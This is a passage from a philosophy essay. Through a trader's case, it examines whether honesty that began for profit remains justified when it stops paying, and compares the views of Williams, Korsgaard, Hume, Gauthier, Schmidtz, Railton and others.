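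She would also be wrong to conclude that the medicine doesn't work. Likewise, the trader can't infer from the origin of her honesty that it isn't worth having. *Vindicating Reasons* urges caution about using genealogy to assess values, because genealogy could play a fundamental role only if it uncovered all the reasons for holding them. The trader's profits explain how she came to value honesty, but the tourist's interest in knowing what he is buying may be a good reason for honesty even though it never earned her anything. The same caution applies to Williams's use of genealogy to support truthfulness.

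A debunker could reply that the trader sees the tourist's interest as a reason only because of how she learned to think. That is true, but she also learned to see profit as a reason. If being learned were enough to discredit a concern, she would have to distrust nearly all her concerns, including many the knave appeals to.

Some histories are more damaging. If the trader had come to value honesty only because she believed a god would punish liars, and then lost that belief, she might find no reason left to value it. Queloz notes that Williams's genealogy gives truthfulness limited support because it reveals no such self-deception behind it. The trader may have to give up the belief that she has always hated lying, but she can do that without changing her mind about what lies do to people.

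In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard turned this idea into a general test. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, and the desire gives them a reason only if they can then endorse acting on it. Korsgaard found versions of this test in Hume, Mill and Williams, but she thought endorsing a disposition in general was not enough. She imagines a lawyer whose dead client has left a fortune to medical research. The lawyer then finds a later, valid will that leaves it to a worthless nephew. If she follows Hume's theory, she knows she disapproves of suppressing wills because doing so generally harms society, but she can also see that suppressing this one would do good. She may still feel disapproval, but on Hume's theory she has no reason to obey it.

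The trader could likewise be glad to be an honest person and still ask why she should be honest with this tourist. Korsgaard, drawing on Kant, answers that the test applies to each motive as it arises, and that a person must be able to will the principle she acts on as a law for everyone. Keeping quiet about a flaw works only because buyers expect sellers to mention flaws, so the trader cannot will that all sellers keep quiet whenever a buyer is leaving town. Korsgaard also thinks people are obliged to do whatever is necessary to remain someone they can value being. If the trader would no longer recognise herself after cheating the tourist, she has a reason not to do it.

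G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour could pass the last part of this test. Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso has a kind of obligation to his code, but argued that if he reflected far enough, he would see that he must value humanity in everyone and give up his way of life. Many philosophers doubt that reflection alone would lead him to that conclusion. Reflective endorsement is therefore better evidence that an end is the trader's own than that it is good.

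### What should the trader do when honesty stops paying?

Suppose customers begin to buy from whoever is cheapest and stop caring who told them the truth. The trader can still pay her rent, but she earns a fifth less than she would by hiding flaws in her goods, and she doesn't expect this to change.

| View | What she should do |
|---|---|
| The sensible knave | Hide flaws whenever discovery is unlikely |
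| Gauthier's revised test | Pay the weaver for cloth she has already had, but drop a general policy that now leaves her worse off |
| Hume | Stay honest, if she still feels reluctant to cheat |
| Schmidtz | Keep the end unless it leaves her with less to live for |
| Railton, if her background aim is her own happiness | Keep it only while an honest life is the happiest one open to her |
| Railton, if her background aim is the general good | Keep it while having it does more good than losing it would |
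| Williams | Keep it, because people still need truthfulness and she can still make sense of valuing it |
| Korsgaard | Warn the tourist, because she could not endorse a principle of keeping quiet |

Under Parfit's argument, she could not defend an honest act merely by saying that her honesty had once been profitable, but the argument contains no recommendation of its own. Stocker would want her to warn the tourist for his own sake, not because a theory justified her motive.

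The knave and Gauthier tell the trader to change because they judge her honesty by her other interests. She cared about profit before she cared about honesty, but that doesn't make profit the standard for judging her honesty. Schmidtz points out that real people sometimes ask whether maximising profit is worth doing, which the purely self-interested agent of economic models never does. He compares the ends people start with to a launching pad, which a rocket no longer needs after it takes off. If the trader considers what she would gain by cheating and what it would do to her customers, and still prefers to be honest, she doesn't need to justify that preference by its profits.
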